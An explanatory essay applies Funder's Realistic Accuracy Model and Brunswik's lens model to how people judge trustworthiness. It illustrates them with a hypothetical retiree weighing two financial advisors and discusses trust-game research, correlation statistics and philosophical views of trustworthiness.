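# The Realistic Accuracy Model and judging trustworthiness: which cues are valid and how people weigh them

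## Trust, trustworthiness and the cues that connect them

The Realistic Accuracy Model, which the psychologist David Funder published in 1995, is a theory of how people judge one another's character correctly. According to Funder, an accurate judgment takes four steps: the other person does something relevant to the trait, the judge is able to perceive it, the judge notices it, and the judge interprets it correctly. Trustworthiness is a difficult trait for any such theory because a person who means to cheat has good reason to look honest. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues apply the model to judgments of whether a machine deserves trust.

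Ruth, a hypothetical retired teacher, has $80,000 to invest and is choosing between two financial advisors. Keller has twenty years of experience, answers every question immediately, and earns a commission on the funds he sells. Doyle has three years of experience, charges a flat fee, and twice said in one meeting that she would have to look something up. Ruth can't observe how either advisor would treat her money over the next ten years, so she has to guess from their offices, manner, fees and what the neighbors say about them.

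### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers use the word "trust" more narrowly than most people do. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Rousseau and colleagues' 1998 definition also combines accepting vulnerability with expecting the other to act well. In *Can I Trust You?*, Marsh, Garg and colleagues (2025) treat the 1998 definition as the most general one available.

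Ruth trusts Keller if she is willing to let him run the account without checking each trade because she expects him to run it well. This definition excludes several cases that look like trust. If Keller puts every client into whichever fund pays him most, Ruth can predict him perfectly but has no wish to depend on him. If a regulator inspects every trade and refunds any client whom an advisor cheats, Ruth might hand over her money even though she thinks Keller is a crook, since she has little to lose. Mayer and colleagues class this as cooperation without trust. They also exclude bets on nature. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but the weather is not a party that acts toward him. The stock market is similar. If prices fall and Ruth loses a tenth of her savings, she has had bad luck rather than a bad advisor, though it can be hard for her to tell the two apart.

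Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude of willingness to risk a loss, from trusting behavior, an act that exposes a person to loss, such as signing a transfer form. In their model, a person compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation and acts if the trust is greater.

Some writers have also used "trustworthiness" for a property of the person being trusted, and others for people's impression of that property. Schlicker and colleagues call the first actual trustworthiness, which here is how far Keller, the advisor, would live up to Ruth's reliance on him if she placed the money with him. They call the second perceived trustworthiness, which is Ruth's estimate of that.

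A person's actual trustworthiness can change separately from someone else's estimate of it, willingness to depend on that person, and plans to do so, and each of these can also change without the others. In March Keller's firm starts paying a bonus on one expensive fund, and he begins to steer clients toward it. He has become less trustworthy, but Ruth sees the same office and the same manner, so her estimate, willingness and plans stay the same. In April a former client praises Doyle. Ruth now rates Doyle higher, though Doyle has not changed. But Ruth once lost money to a man with excellent references, and she is no more willing than before to depend on anyone. Her brother would rate Doyle the same as Ruth does and would trust her tomorrow. Mayer and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to propensity to trust, a stable, general willingness to trust other people.

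People's behavior can change even when their trust doesn't. Ruth might let Doyle invest $5,000 but not the full $80,000, because more is at stake. She might also sign with an advisor she distrusts because a tax deadline falls the next day or because everyone in her family uses him. Schlicker and colleagues cite time pressure and conformity as reasons an act can look like trust when it isn't. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of trustworthiness may also be a poor guide to whom people trust, so it matters a good deal whether an experiment measured ratings, trust or behavior.

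### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers had proposed between one and ten characteristics that lead people to trust someone. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. An advisor who always follows the rule of earning as much as possible from every client is consistent, but he lacks integrity in this sense unless the client approves of the rule.

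An advisor can have one of these and lack another. Doyle may be fond of Ruth and scrupulous about fees, and still cost her money by not knowing that a large withdrawal this year will push Ruth into a higher tax bracket. Mayer and colleagues similarly describe a well-meaning mentor who damages a protégé's career by not knowing whom in the company to tell what. Keller may know the tax code thoroughly and recommend the high-commission fund anyway.

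Other combinations are less obvious. An advisor might have ability and integrity but no particular attachment to Ruth. He discloses every fee and breaks no rule, but he does not call her when her circumstances change, because no rule requires it. Another advisor might look after Ruth at his other clients' expense, getting her into share offerings ahead of them. He is benevolent toward her. Mayer and colleagues discuss a manager of this type and leave open whether such a manager is trustworthy. The favored employee has no complaint so far, but may wonder how long it will be before the manager betrays her as well.

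Ability, in particular, does not carry over from one task to another. Ruth may sensibly rely on Keller to pick a bond fund but not to advise her on a will, so asking whether she trusts him is incomplete without naming the task. People also tend to get evidence of integrity and benevolence at different times. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when a person can already learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more later, once the two have dealt with each other.

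Their model treats all three as perceptions. Benevolence, for instance, is the extent to which the judge *believes* that the other person means well. To assess accuracy, we have to compare each perception with what the person is actually like. For example, we would compare Ruth's belief that Keller is able with his actual ability.

### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is the standard account of how people infer a hidden fact from visible evidence. The image of a lens came from his colleague Fritz Heider (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*), and Brunswik added the experiments and the numbers. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate the model with a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. She cannot measure them, but she can count floors, compare a tower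 with its neighbors, or recall how tall her own building is. Each cue sometimes misleads her, and when another building hides one cue, she can use a different one.

The diagram has the hidden fact on the left, the cues in a column in the middle, and the judgment on the right. Lines spread from the fact to the cues and then converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens. For Ruth, the hidden fact is Keller's trustworthiness, and the cues are his years in business, his fees, the complaints on file, his steady gaze and his good furniture. The strength of each line on the left represents how closely the cue goes with the trait, which may not match the strength of the line on the right, which represents how much weight Ruth gives the cue.

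The links on the left side are imperfect because one cause can have several effects and one effect can have several causes. Keller's good furniture, for example, may come from grateful clients, overcharged clients or a rich relative. Cues also overlap. Keller's suit and furniture both reflect his income, so if Ruth counts them as two points in his favor, she counts his income twice. The links on the right side are imperfect because the same person often judges the same cues differently on different occasions.

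Brunswik worked mainly on visual perception, but according to *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* he also proposed versions of the model for judging people. Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test.

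### How strong is a cue?

Researchers usually express the strength of each line as a correlation, written *r*. Suppose several hundred advisors each have two scores, one for years in business and one for how well they served clients. The correlation is positive if advisors who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. It is 0 when there is neither tendency, and 1 when the pairs of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. A negative correlation can be just as useful to Ruth, because if complaints go with bad service, she should look for an advisor with few of them.

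For someone choosing between two people, the handiest translation is a probability. Pick two advisors at random and ask how often the one who is higher on the cue is also the more trustworthy. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe this as the chance that two random individuals keep the same order on both variables. If both scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a formula that Dunlap published in 1994 gives the answer:

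chance = 0.5 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For *r* = .21, the arcsine is about .212 radians. Dividing by π gives .067, and adding .5 gives a chance of about 57 percent. Karl Wuensch reports Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights in *CL*, a teaching note from East Carolina University. The heights correlate at .40, and the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63 percent of the time.

*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) collects familiar comparisons for correlations of various sizes, and most of the comparisons in the table come from it.

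| Correlation | Something about that strong | Out of 100 random pairs, times the advisor higher on the cue is the more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two unrelated things | 50 |
| .14 | Taking a painkiller such as ibuprofen, and relief from pain | 54 |
| .21 | The average published effect in social psychology | 57 |
| .40 | Fathers' heights and sons' heights | 63 |
| .56 | Between height and weight in US adults (.44) and sex and height (.67) | 69 |

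Choosing by a cue with a correlation of .14 therefore gives about four more correct choices in a hundred than a coin toss. That is worth very little to Ruth, who will choose once, but it may be worth a lot to a bank that hires five hundred advisors. Funder and Ozer illustrate this with baseball. A batter's skill correlates only about .06 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet over the 550 or so turns in a season, the difference between a good and a poor batter is worth millions of dollars in salary.

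Many writers square the correlation and call the result "variance explained," which turns .14 into 2 percent and .56 into 31 percent. Funder and Ozer think this is badly misleading, and they give a convincing example. Suppose someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates .45 with the payoff and the dime's .89, which matches the dime being worth twice as much. Squaring gives 20 and 80 percent, as if the dime were worth four times as much. By the same reasoning, a cue at .56 is four times as strong as a cue at .14, not sixteen times.

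The two sides of the lens are measured by a validity coefficient, the correlation between a cue and the actual trait, and a utilization coefficient, the correlation between a cue and people's judgments of the trait. Suppose, with invented figures, that confident speech correlates .05 with how well advisors serve their clients and .56 with how trustworthy clients think they are, while upheld complaints correlate −.40 with good service and only −.05 with clients' judgments. Both coefficients are needed to see that these clients rely on a nearly worthless cue and largely ignore a good one.

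The arithmetic is simple enough. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, the researchers correlated the average rating of each cue with the average judgment of a trait to find utilization, and with people's average ratings of themselves to find validity. The catch is that validity requires a score for the actual trait. Self-ratings may do for some traits, but an advisor's own opinion of his honesty is not much of a standard. Hammond had IQ tests to compare with, so he could also correlate each clinician's estimates with the truth, and the median for the ten was .47. (The lens model equation breaks an overall figure like this one into its parts.)

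### The trust game

Trustworthiness has no standard test comparable to an IQ test, so many experimenters use a game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, describes the rules. Suppose Ruth is the first player and Keller the second, although in the original experiment neither would know who the other was. Each starts with $10. Ruth may send Keller any part of hers, and she sends all of it. The experimenter triples the money, so Keller receives $30 and has $40. He may return as much as he likes, or nothing, and he returns $15. Ruth finishes with $15 and Keller with $25, so both do better than if she had sent nothing and each had kept $10. If Keller had returned nothing, he would have finished with $40 and Ruth with zero.

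Ruth and Keller play once, anonymously and without a contract. Keller gains no reputation by returning money, and Ruth cannot punish him for keeping it. If both cared only about their own money and knew this about each other, Keller would keep everything, so Ruth would send nothing.

The amount Ruth sends is trusting behavior. The share Keller returns, here half of the tripled sum, measures his actual trustworthiness. If the experimenter asks Ruth beforehand how much she expects back, her answer measures perceived trustworthiness. The game leaves out ability almost entirely, since returning money takes no skill, so it reveals much more about Keller's honesty than about his grasp of bond funds. The amount sent also reflects things other than trust. A generous player might send $10 expecting nothing back, and a player who enjoys a gamble might send it to someone she considers untrustworthy.

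## The four steps of the Realistic Accuracy Model

### Errors and mistakes

When Funder published the model in 1995, psychologists had spent decades studying how people misjudge one another and little time on how often they judge correctly. From the 1930s to the early 1950s, researchers had studied accuracy by asking people to judge friends, strangers and people on film. They compared the answers with test scores, clinicians' opinions or, most often, other people's judgments. In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed that the accuracy scores in this research combined several components. Suppose Ruth rates every advisor in town 8 out of 10 for honesty, and most of them deserve about an 8. Her ratings are close to the truth, though she can't tell which advisors are more honest. According to *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987), many psychologists thought Cronbach's criticisms were insurmountable, partly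 because the mathematics was difficult, and the research nearly stopped. Funder thought Cronbach had shown only that researchers must separate the components. *Accuracy*, a book chapter on the same dispute, also finds no conflict between separating them and using Funder's model or Brunswik's lens model.

Psychologists turned instead to the process of judgment. They gave volunteers artificial problems and counted each departure from perfectly rational reasoning as an error. Such errors soon filled whole books, and many readers concluded that people must be poor judges of each other. Funder replied that this doesn't follow. He called a wrong answer about a laboratory stimulus an error and a wrong judgment in real life a mistake, and he argued that the habits behind an error may give correct answers outside the laboratory.

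He compared social errors with optical illusions. In the railroad-lines illusion, two lines converge toward the top of the page like tracks running to the horizon, with two short bars of equal length, one near the top and one near the bottom. The upper bar looks longer. On a real track it would be, because a distant object that fills as much of the eye's image as a nearby one is generally larger. People who study vision treat the illusion as a clue to how sight works, not as evidence that it works badly.

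In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris gave people essays in favor of Fidel Castro and told them that the writers had no choice about what to write. Readers still tended to think the writers supported Castro. Funder pointed out that in ordinary conversation, people give information only when they think it is relevant. The experimenter gave readers an essay and then asked what its writer believed, a question they could hardly answer without using the essay. When Quattrone instead asked readers in a similar experiment to estimate the pressures on the writer, they overestimated them.

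This argument shows only that an error is not necessarily a mistake. Funder also discussed a quiz experiment by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, who randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants and let the questioners write the questions. Contestants afterward rated themselves as less knowledgeable than the questioners, although anyone looks knowledgeable when choosing the topics. Funder answered that people can overextend a rule only if they have already learned it, and that the rule here, that better performance usually means greater ability, is sound. But Ruth's meeting with Keller resembles the quiz, because he picks the topics and she struggles with his questions about her tolerance for risk. If she concludes from this that he is an expert, she has made a mistake as well as an error.

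To find out how often that happens, researchers have to study judgments of real people and compare them with something outside the laboratory. Funder proposed two standards: whether different judges agree, and whether their judgments predict what the person does later. In his 1999 book *Personality Judgment*, he defined accuracy as "the relation between what is perceived and what is." This definition assumes that people really have traits, which also needs to be defended.

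### From the act to the judgment

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter of Funder's textbook from W. W. Norton, uses an example of courage to illustrate the four steps. Someone runs into a burning building and saves the family inside. A passer-by can judge the rescuer's courage from the rescue only if she is on that street, notices what is happening, and understands what she has seen. The four steps also apply when Ruth judges an advisor.

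**Relevance** requires the target to do something that depends on the trait. Suppose Doyle's firm overcharges a client by $900, and Doyle, who would have received part of the money, reports it. A less honest advisor would probably have kept quiet, so the report is informative. Relevance fails when honest and dishonest advisors act alike. Suppose every fund on Keller's list pays him the same commission during his first year with Ruth. She attends every meeting, reads everything he sends and would correctly interpret a self-serving recommendation, but he has no reason to make one. That year teaches her very little about what he will do once his firm offers a bonus. Psychologists call a setting that pushes everyone toward the same behavior a strong situation. Funder's example is a bus, where extraverts and introverts both just sit there, whereas at a party they are easy to tell apart.

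**Availability.** The revealing act also has to happen where the judge can perceive it. The overcharged client gets a refund and a letter of explanation, so he can see Doyle's honesty. Ruth never hears about it, because the firm doesn't discuss one client's account with another. She would have noticed and understood the episode if she had been able to see it. Judges sometimes cause this failure themselves. In the W. W. Norton chapter, a boss who reacts angrily to bad news leads employees to hide their mistakes, and so has no idea how well they are doing. An advisor may likewise hide mistakes from a client who shouts about every loss.

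**Detection.** Keller's contract discloses his bonus on page 14. If Ruth noticed the line, she would see at once that the bonus gives him a reason to steer her toward the expensive fund. But her grandson is telling her about his exams while she reads the contract, and she skips the line. Funder mentions tense and distracting circumstances as a common cause of failure at this step. He suggests they may lead people to judge each other poorly on first dates and at job interviews, and a first meeting about one's life savings is probably at least as tense.

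**Utilization.** Ruth hears Doyle say that she would have to look something up and takes it for incompetence. Suppose Doyle knows as much as Keller and says this only when a wrong answer could cost the client money. Then the remark was relevant and available to Ruth, and she detected it. Her only mistake was in interpreting it. She can also fail at this step by misjudging a cue's importance. She might recognize Keller's bonus as a conflict of interest but wrongly give more weight to his twenty years of experience.

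The utilization step differs from the utilization coefficient. If confident speech strongly influences clients' judgments of trustworthiness but does not indicate whether someone is trustworthy, the coefficient is high even though the clients have failed at the utilization step.

### Why the steps multiply

Each step can succeed only if the earlier ones have. If 100 clients have advisors who would cheat them given the chance, and each step succeeds 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, then 80 of the advisors do something revealing. Of their 80 clients, 64 are in a position to see it, about 51 notice it, and about 41 interpret it correctly.

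.8 × .8 × .8 × .8 = .41

So four fairly reliable steps succeed together less than half the time. If three steps succeed 90 percent of the time and the remaining one only 20 percent, the result is much worse:

.9 × .9 × .9 × .2 = .15

The total is the same whichever step is weak. Perfecting one of the strong steps raises it only to .16, while improving the weak step from .2 to .4 doubles it to .29. A client who never sees any relevant behavior will therefore gain almost nothing from learning to reason better. Yet most attempts to improve people's judgment have focused on reasoning, according to the W. W. Norton chapter. Funder suggests that judges can also draw out cues by asking questions and steering the conversation. For example, Ruth could ask Keller to compare two funds that pay him different commissions.

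According to Funder's textbook, an accurate judgment requires success at all four steps. Letzring (2019), in *The Realistic Accuracy Model*, discusses both the necessity of each step and the "multiplicativeness" of the steps. Each step could be necessary without the steps being multiplicative. If accuracy equaled the weakest step, a zero at any step would still give zero, but four steps at .8 would give .8 rather than the .41 that multiplying gives. Multiplying is correct when each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, as in the example of the 100 clients.

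The product is still easy to misread. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post about a forecast that multiplied the probabilities of the stages in Donald Trump's path to the nomination, warns that people who do this often forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and that listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Keller gives off more than one cue in a year. If three cues each have an independent .41 chance of getting through, at least one gets through about 79 percent of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since a client too distracted to read the contract will tend to miss other things too.

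The share of clients who end up with the right answer is higher than .41, because the other 59 of the 100 can guess. If they each toss a coin between "honest" and "dishonest," about 30 of them will be right by luck, bringing the total to roughly 70.

### Good judges, good targets and good information

Funder's *Accurate Personality Judgment* (2012) names four moderators, or factors that make accuracy more or less likely: the judge, the target, the trait and the information. Each affects accuracy through particular steps of the model.

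A good judge detects more cues and interprets them better. Psychologists have looked for such people for most of a century, with mixed results. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* notes that people's accuracy scores for single traits typically correlate very weakly with each other, so someone who is quick to recognize a boring person may be bad at recognizing a dishonest one.

Some good judges may be accurate because they know what most people are like. Funder reports that people who tend to describe others favorably also tend to be more accurate, because most people are fairly honest and kind. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* calls this normative accuracy, as opposed to distinctive accuracy, which is seeing how a person differs from the average. Ruth can achieve normative accuracy by assuming that both advisors are reasonably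 honest, but she needs distinctive accuracy to choose between them.

A good target behaves in character, which helps relevance, and does so in many settings, which helps availability. Acquaintances who know such a person from different parts of their life describe them similarly. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* cites earlier findings that well-adjusted people, including those with high self-esteem, give more relevant cues to their personalities. Targets also seem to differ from one another much more than judges do. In a study of 380 people described in the W. W. Norton chapter, Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated a spread of .20 among targets and .04 among judges.

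If the steps multiply, a judge's skill should show only when the target provides relevant cues that the judge can observe, so good judges may seem rarer than they are. Suppose a skilled judge succeeds 90 percent of the time at detection and 90 percent at utilization, and a less skilled judge succeeds 60 percent of the time at each. With an open target, whose relevance and availability are both .9, the skilled judge scores .66 and the less skilled one .29. With a closed target, at .3 for both, they score .07 and .03, so the gap almost disappears even though their skills haven't changed.

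*Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2018) tested this prediction in four large samples. As the model implies, people assessed as good judges formed more accurate impressions when judging good targets. Judges' general tendency to see others favorably did not interact with the target in a similar way, so it is unlikely to explain the result. The result counts against any theory in which a judge's skill adds the same amount to accuracy whoever the target is. It doesn't show that the steps multiply, because the same pattern would be expected if accuracy equaled the weakest step.

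If the finding also applies to honesty, shrewdness may do little to help Ruth judge an advisor who intends to cheat, because such an advisor takes care to be a bad target. This is an extrapolation, since the study was about personality in general, not honesty under temptation.

Good information can mean more information or better information. Spending a long time with someone, in varied settings, makes more behavior available and gives the judge more chances to notice a pattern. Blackman and Funder had people watch between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then describe one of the speakers. With more viewing time, agreement between the viewers' descriptions and the speaker's own rose from .21 to .27, while agreement among the viewers hardly changed, from .24 to .26. Funder's explanation is that viewers at first rely on shared stereotypes, so they agree with each other even where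 they are wrong. If five neighbors who have each met Keller once all call him solid, their agreement may come from a shared stereotype rather than from independent evidence about him.

Situations that bring out a trait give better information about it. In another study that Funder describes, people who watched strangers give a short speech on camera, a stressful task, judged the strangers' neuroticism more accurately than people who watched them in a relaxed setting. By the same reasoning, Ruth would learn more about an advisor's integrity from one occasion when honesty cost him money than from a year of pleasant lunches.

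### Is trustworthiness a good trait?

The remaining moderator is the trait itself. A good trait shows in many contexts and is easy to see. Talkativeness is an excellent one, and even strangers who have watched a person for a few minutes tend to agree about it. Tendencies to worry and ruminate are much harder to judge because other people can't see them directly. *The Social Salience of Students’ Sub clinical Psychopathic Personality* gives conscientiousness as another easy case, because it goes with smart dress, which anyone can see at a first meeting.

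Honesty has no such obvious cue. Serving the client well is usually in an advisor's own interest, so his honesty is rarely tested. An advisor who does give in to temptation has good reason to hide it, whereas talkative people don't hide their talking. Honesty is also a highly evaluative trait, meaning that one end of the scale is plainly better than the other, so people claim to be honest whether or not they are. Keller and Doyle, for example, will both say that they put their clients first.

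Some parts of trustworthiness are easier to judge than others. One study in Funder's textbook found that people could judge conscientiousness with some accuracy after five seconds of observation, but needed at least several minutes to judge agreeableness. Ruth may therefore learn whether an advisor is orderly well before she learns whether he is kind. Human and Biesanz also found that new acquaintances of highly readable people could accurately judge traits that are usually difficult to observe, such as "does a thorough job" and "has a forgiving nature." The difficulty therefore depends partly on the person being judged, and an honest person who is easy to read may be quite easy to recognize as honest.

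Personality researchers measure a trait close to integrity, called Honesty-Humility. The HEXACO model adds it as a sixth factor to a version of the Big Five. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* quotes its definition as "the tendency to be fair and genuine in dealing with others," even when one could exploit them without suffering for it. Its four facets are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. People who score low on it behave more dishonestly.

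*Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* tested how well other people can see intellectual humility, a narrower relative of Honesty-Humility. It compared people's self-ratings with ratings by others, mostly friends, relatives and romantic partners, who had known them for fourteen years on average. The correlation was .47 for intellectual modesty, .34 for open-mindedness, and slightly under .30 for the other two scales. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of .47 means that of two people chosen at random, the one whom others rate as more modest also rates himself as more modest 66 percent of the time. At .28, the lowest of the four, the figure is 59 percent. This is low agreement for people who have known each other so long, and strangers would presumably do worse. Being modest about one's intellect is also very different from refusing a bribe.

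Self-ratings are also a doubtful standard for honesty. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* reports Honesty-Humility scores for 366 people in an experiment on cheating. Those who cheated on their own initiative rated themselves 3.18 on average, and those who played fairly rated themselves 3.30. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance, and the data were about twice as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. One experiment doesn't overturn the broader finding that low scorers cheat more. But a friend who rated one of these cheaters as dishonest could have been right and still been counted as inaccurate, because the cheater had rated himself as honest.

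### Objections to the model

A skeptic could call the four steps a checklist rather than a theory, because after any wrong judgment it is easy to name a step that failed but hard to show that the failure wasn't at a different one. For example, Funder says that people avoid certain topics around a touchy person, and he counts this as a failure of relevance. When employees hide their mistakes from an angry boss, he counts it as a failure of availability. These cases differ because the employees have done the revealing thing and concealed it, while the touchy person's acquaintances never do it. But neither the boss nor the touchy person could tell which kind of failure had left them ignorant.

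Even so, the model has produced predictions that could have turned out false, such as the interaction between good judges and good targets. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, also drew hypotheses from it about which traits and what information allow accurate judgment, and examined them in three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Funder cites one of the three as evidence that the information people gain in closer relationships improves accuracy. The model predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. It has also been of limited practical help so far. *Training and Improving Accuracy of Personality Trait Judgments* outlines training methods that fit the model, but says that developing effective ones will take more research.

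The steps are also hard to measure separately. Researchers usually have a score for the trait and a score for the judgment, and have to guess what happened in between. In the invented figures for financial advisors, upheld complaints correlated only −.05 with clients' judgments. The clients may have had no access to the complaint records, overlooked them, or read them but given them little weight. The correlation would be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Publishing the records would address the first problem, printing them in larger type the second, and explaining what they mean the third.

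Experimenters can partly separate the steps by holding some of them fixed. If everyone watches the same video, the same behavior is available to all of them, so differences between viewers must come from detection or utilization. Those two are harder to separate because, when asked what they noticed, a viewer who saw a cue and forgot it gives the same answer as one who never saw it. Funder assigns remembering to the utilization step, so forgetting the cue is a failure of utilization, while never seeing it is a failure of detection.

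Finally, Funder requires judges to use cues correctly but gives no rule for combining them. Ruth knows that Doyle charges a flat fee, has three years of experience and sometimes needs to look things up, and the model doesn't tell her how to add these together. Brunswik's lens can supply some of the missing arithmetic. If the cues don't overlap, and nothing else connects clients' judgments with the trait, then accuracy is the validity coefficient of each cue times its utilization coefficient, summed over the cues. With the invented figures for confident speech and upheld complaints, that gives

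(.05 × .56) + (−.40 × −.05) = .05

Now suppose clients gave complaints the attention they had been giving to confident speech, and the reverse:

(.05 × .05) + (−.40 × −.56) = .23

Both cases have the same advisors and records. When two advisors are picked at random, the one clients rate higher is more trustworthy about 52% of the time in the first case and about 57% in the second. Real cues overlap, as Keller's suit and furniture do, which makes the simple sum wrong.

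## What it means for someone to be actually trustworthy

Funder's definition of accuracy assumes that people really have the traits that others judge. Applied to trustworthiness, this means that Keller is trustworthy to some degree whatever Ruth or anyone else thinks of him. Philosophers call this kind of view realism. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have fairly stable dispositions to honor or abuse the reliance that others place in them.
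2. These dispositions show in what people do.
3. Several imperfect measures of what people do can converge on the same disposition.
4. Therefore, researchers can score judgments of trustworthiness as more or less accurate.

### Do people have stable dispositions?

Evidence from the trust game is mixed. *Trust Games and Beyond* concludes that the game's measures may reflect reactions to a particular situation more than stable personality traits. The review singles out framing as a concern, because players may interpret even a neutrally worded game differently from the experimenter. One player might regard the tripled money as a loan to repay, and another as winnings. Behavior also depends on the partner. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* describes a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin of 162 replications with more than 23,000 players, who transferred more when they played with a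 real person instead of a simulated one.

A realist can answer that dispositions are conditional. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Keller may serve his clients well when every fund pays him the same, but steer them toward one that pays him more. That disposition could stay the same for thirty years, even though his conduct changes the week a fund starts paying him a bonus. We can say that the bonus made him less trustworthy, or that he was always someone who would give in to a bonus. If Ruth is choosing an advisor for ten years, she needs to know that he would give in.

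This answer is reasonable, but it makes trustworthiness harder to measure. If the trait is a pattern across situations, one round of one game shows only how someone acts in a single situation.

If an advisor instead acted purely on whim, Ruth's guess about him could still be right or wrong, since on any given day he either serves her or doesn't. But nothing he did yesterday would help her guess. Realism can therefore hold despite some instability, whereas Funder's model is of little use without stability, because no cue would be relevant.

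### From conduct to disposition

People with different dispositions often do the same thing. According to *Real or bogus*, a phishing study that used a trust game, the money a player returns reflects both reciprocity and altruism. A generous player might have given the same sum to someone who had never trusted him with anything. Similarly, an advisor who fears the regulator may keep accounts as accurately as one who cares about his clients.

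Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes risk-assessment views, on which people are trustworthy if they are willing to do what others trust them to do, for whatever reason. Other philosophers require a motive such as goodwill. Motives matter to Ruth in practice because they help her predict how an advisor will behave. If the regulator closes its local office, the frightened advisor will probably change and the caring one won't.

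### How imperfect measures converge

Measures of trustworthiness can correlate only weakly with each other even when they all reflect a real disposition. Suppose a researcher has four measures, each of which correlates .50 with the disposition, and their errors are unrelated. Any two of them will correlate only .25 with each other (.50 × .50), but the average of all four will correlate about .76 with the disposition because the errors partly cancel.

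A poor measure also makes judges look less accurate than they are. If clients' judgments correlate .40 with advisors' actual trustworthiness, and the researcher checks those judgments against one of the four measures, the expected correlation is .20. By Dunlap's formula, the clients pick the more trustworthy of two advisors 63 percent of the time, but the researcher would estimate 56 percent.

All of this depends on the errors being unrelated, and sometimes they aren't. Over and Cook note that first impressions of faces are rarely accurate but can influence criminal sentencing. If men who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences, their sentences will match people's impressions of them partly because those impressions influenced the sentences.

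### Four ways to score trustworthiness

One measure of trustworthiness is whether a person returns money in a trust game. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe a version in which the second player receives $40 and either splits it evenly or keeps it all. About 75 percent split it, and people underestimate that share by roughly 20 to 30 percent. The researchers ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every seminar underestimated the share by at least 15 percent. These estimates were about people in general, so they don't show whether the managers could have told which players would split the money.

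The game is usually played anonymously, so it also leaves out what happens between people who know each other. *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness* counts more than two hundred studies of the anonymous game but only a few in which players met face to face or saw each other in motion.

In cheating tasks, experimenters pay people according to results they report themselves, then check for false reports. This measures honesty when lying pays, which is close to integrity. But the money usually comes from a research budget, and someone who would cheat a university out of five dollars might never cheat a client. The task also doesn't measure benevolence, because nobody in it needs looking after.

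**Reports by acquaintances** can draw on years of conduct in real situations. But such a report is itself a judgment, so it can fail at any of the same four steps. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) object that personality researchers usually define accuracy as agreement between ratings, whereas a judge needs to predict the other person's behavior.

**Criminal records** cover serious conduct with real victims, but they omit everyone who was never caught. Most betrayals aren't crimes, so Keller can steer Ruth into an expensive fund for years without breaking a law. Records also include offenses that have little to do with whether others can rely on someone, such as drug possession.

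Real-life records have another gap, because people can't show that they would honor trust until somebody trusts them. A bank, for example, knows which borrowers repaid their loans but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid theirs. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers watched videotapes of 56 people and decided whether to send each one money. Volunteers who learned how all 56 had behaved stopped being too pessimistic about the group. Those who learned only how the people they had trusted behaved remained too pessimistic, as did those who learned nothing.

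### Trustworthy in general, or trustworthy to me?

Suppose Ruth and two strangers each send money to Leo, an old friend of Ruth's, and to Maya, a newer acquaintance of hers. Leo returns 50 percent to Ruth and nothing to either stranger, an average of 17 percent. Maya returns 30 percent to everyone. If Ruth says that Leo is more trustworthy than Maya, her judgment is accurate for how they would treat her, but not for how they treat people on average.

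The philosopher Nancy Nyquist Potter similarly distinguishes *specific* trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from *full* trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone, which she considers a virtue. Karen Jones objects that if full trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nobody can be obliged to show a vice. Yet we sometimes have to be untrustworthy, Jones argues, because when two people count on us to do incompatible things, we have to let one of them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Potter could answer that we have then disappointed someone without being untrustworthy, or that we were untrustworthy only in the specific sense.

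Siuda (2021), in *Essays on Interpersonal Trust and Trustworthiness Detection*, tested whether people can judge who will be trustworthy toward them and who will be trustworthy in general. Participants who had only a short time to get acquainted could not accurately judge who would be trustworthy toward them. In three further studies, participants who already knew each other made these judgments accurately. In two of those studies, they also judged who would be trustworthy in general, but not accurately.

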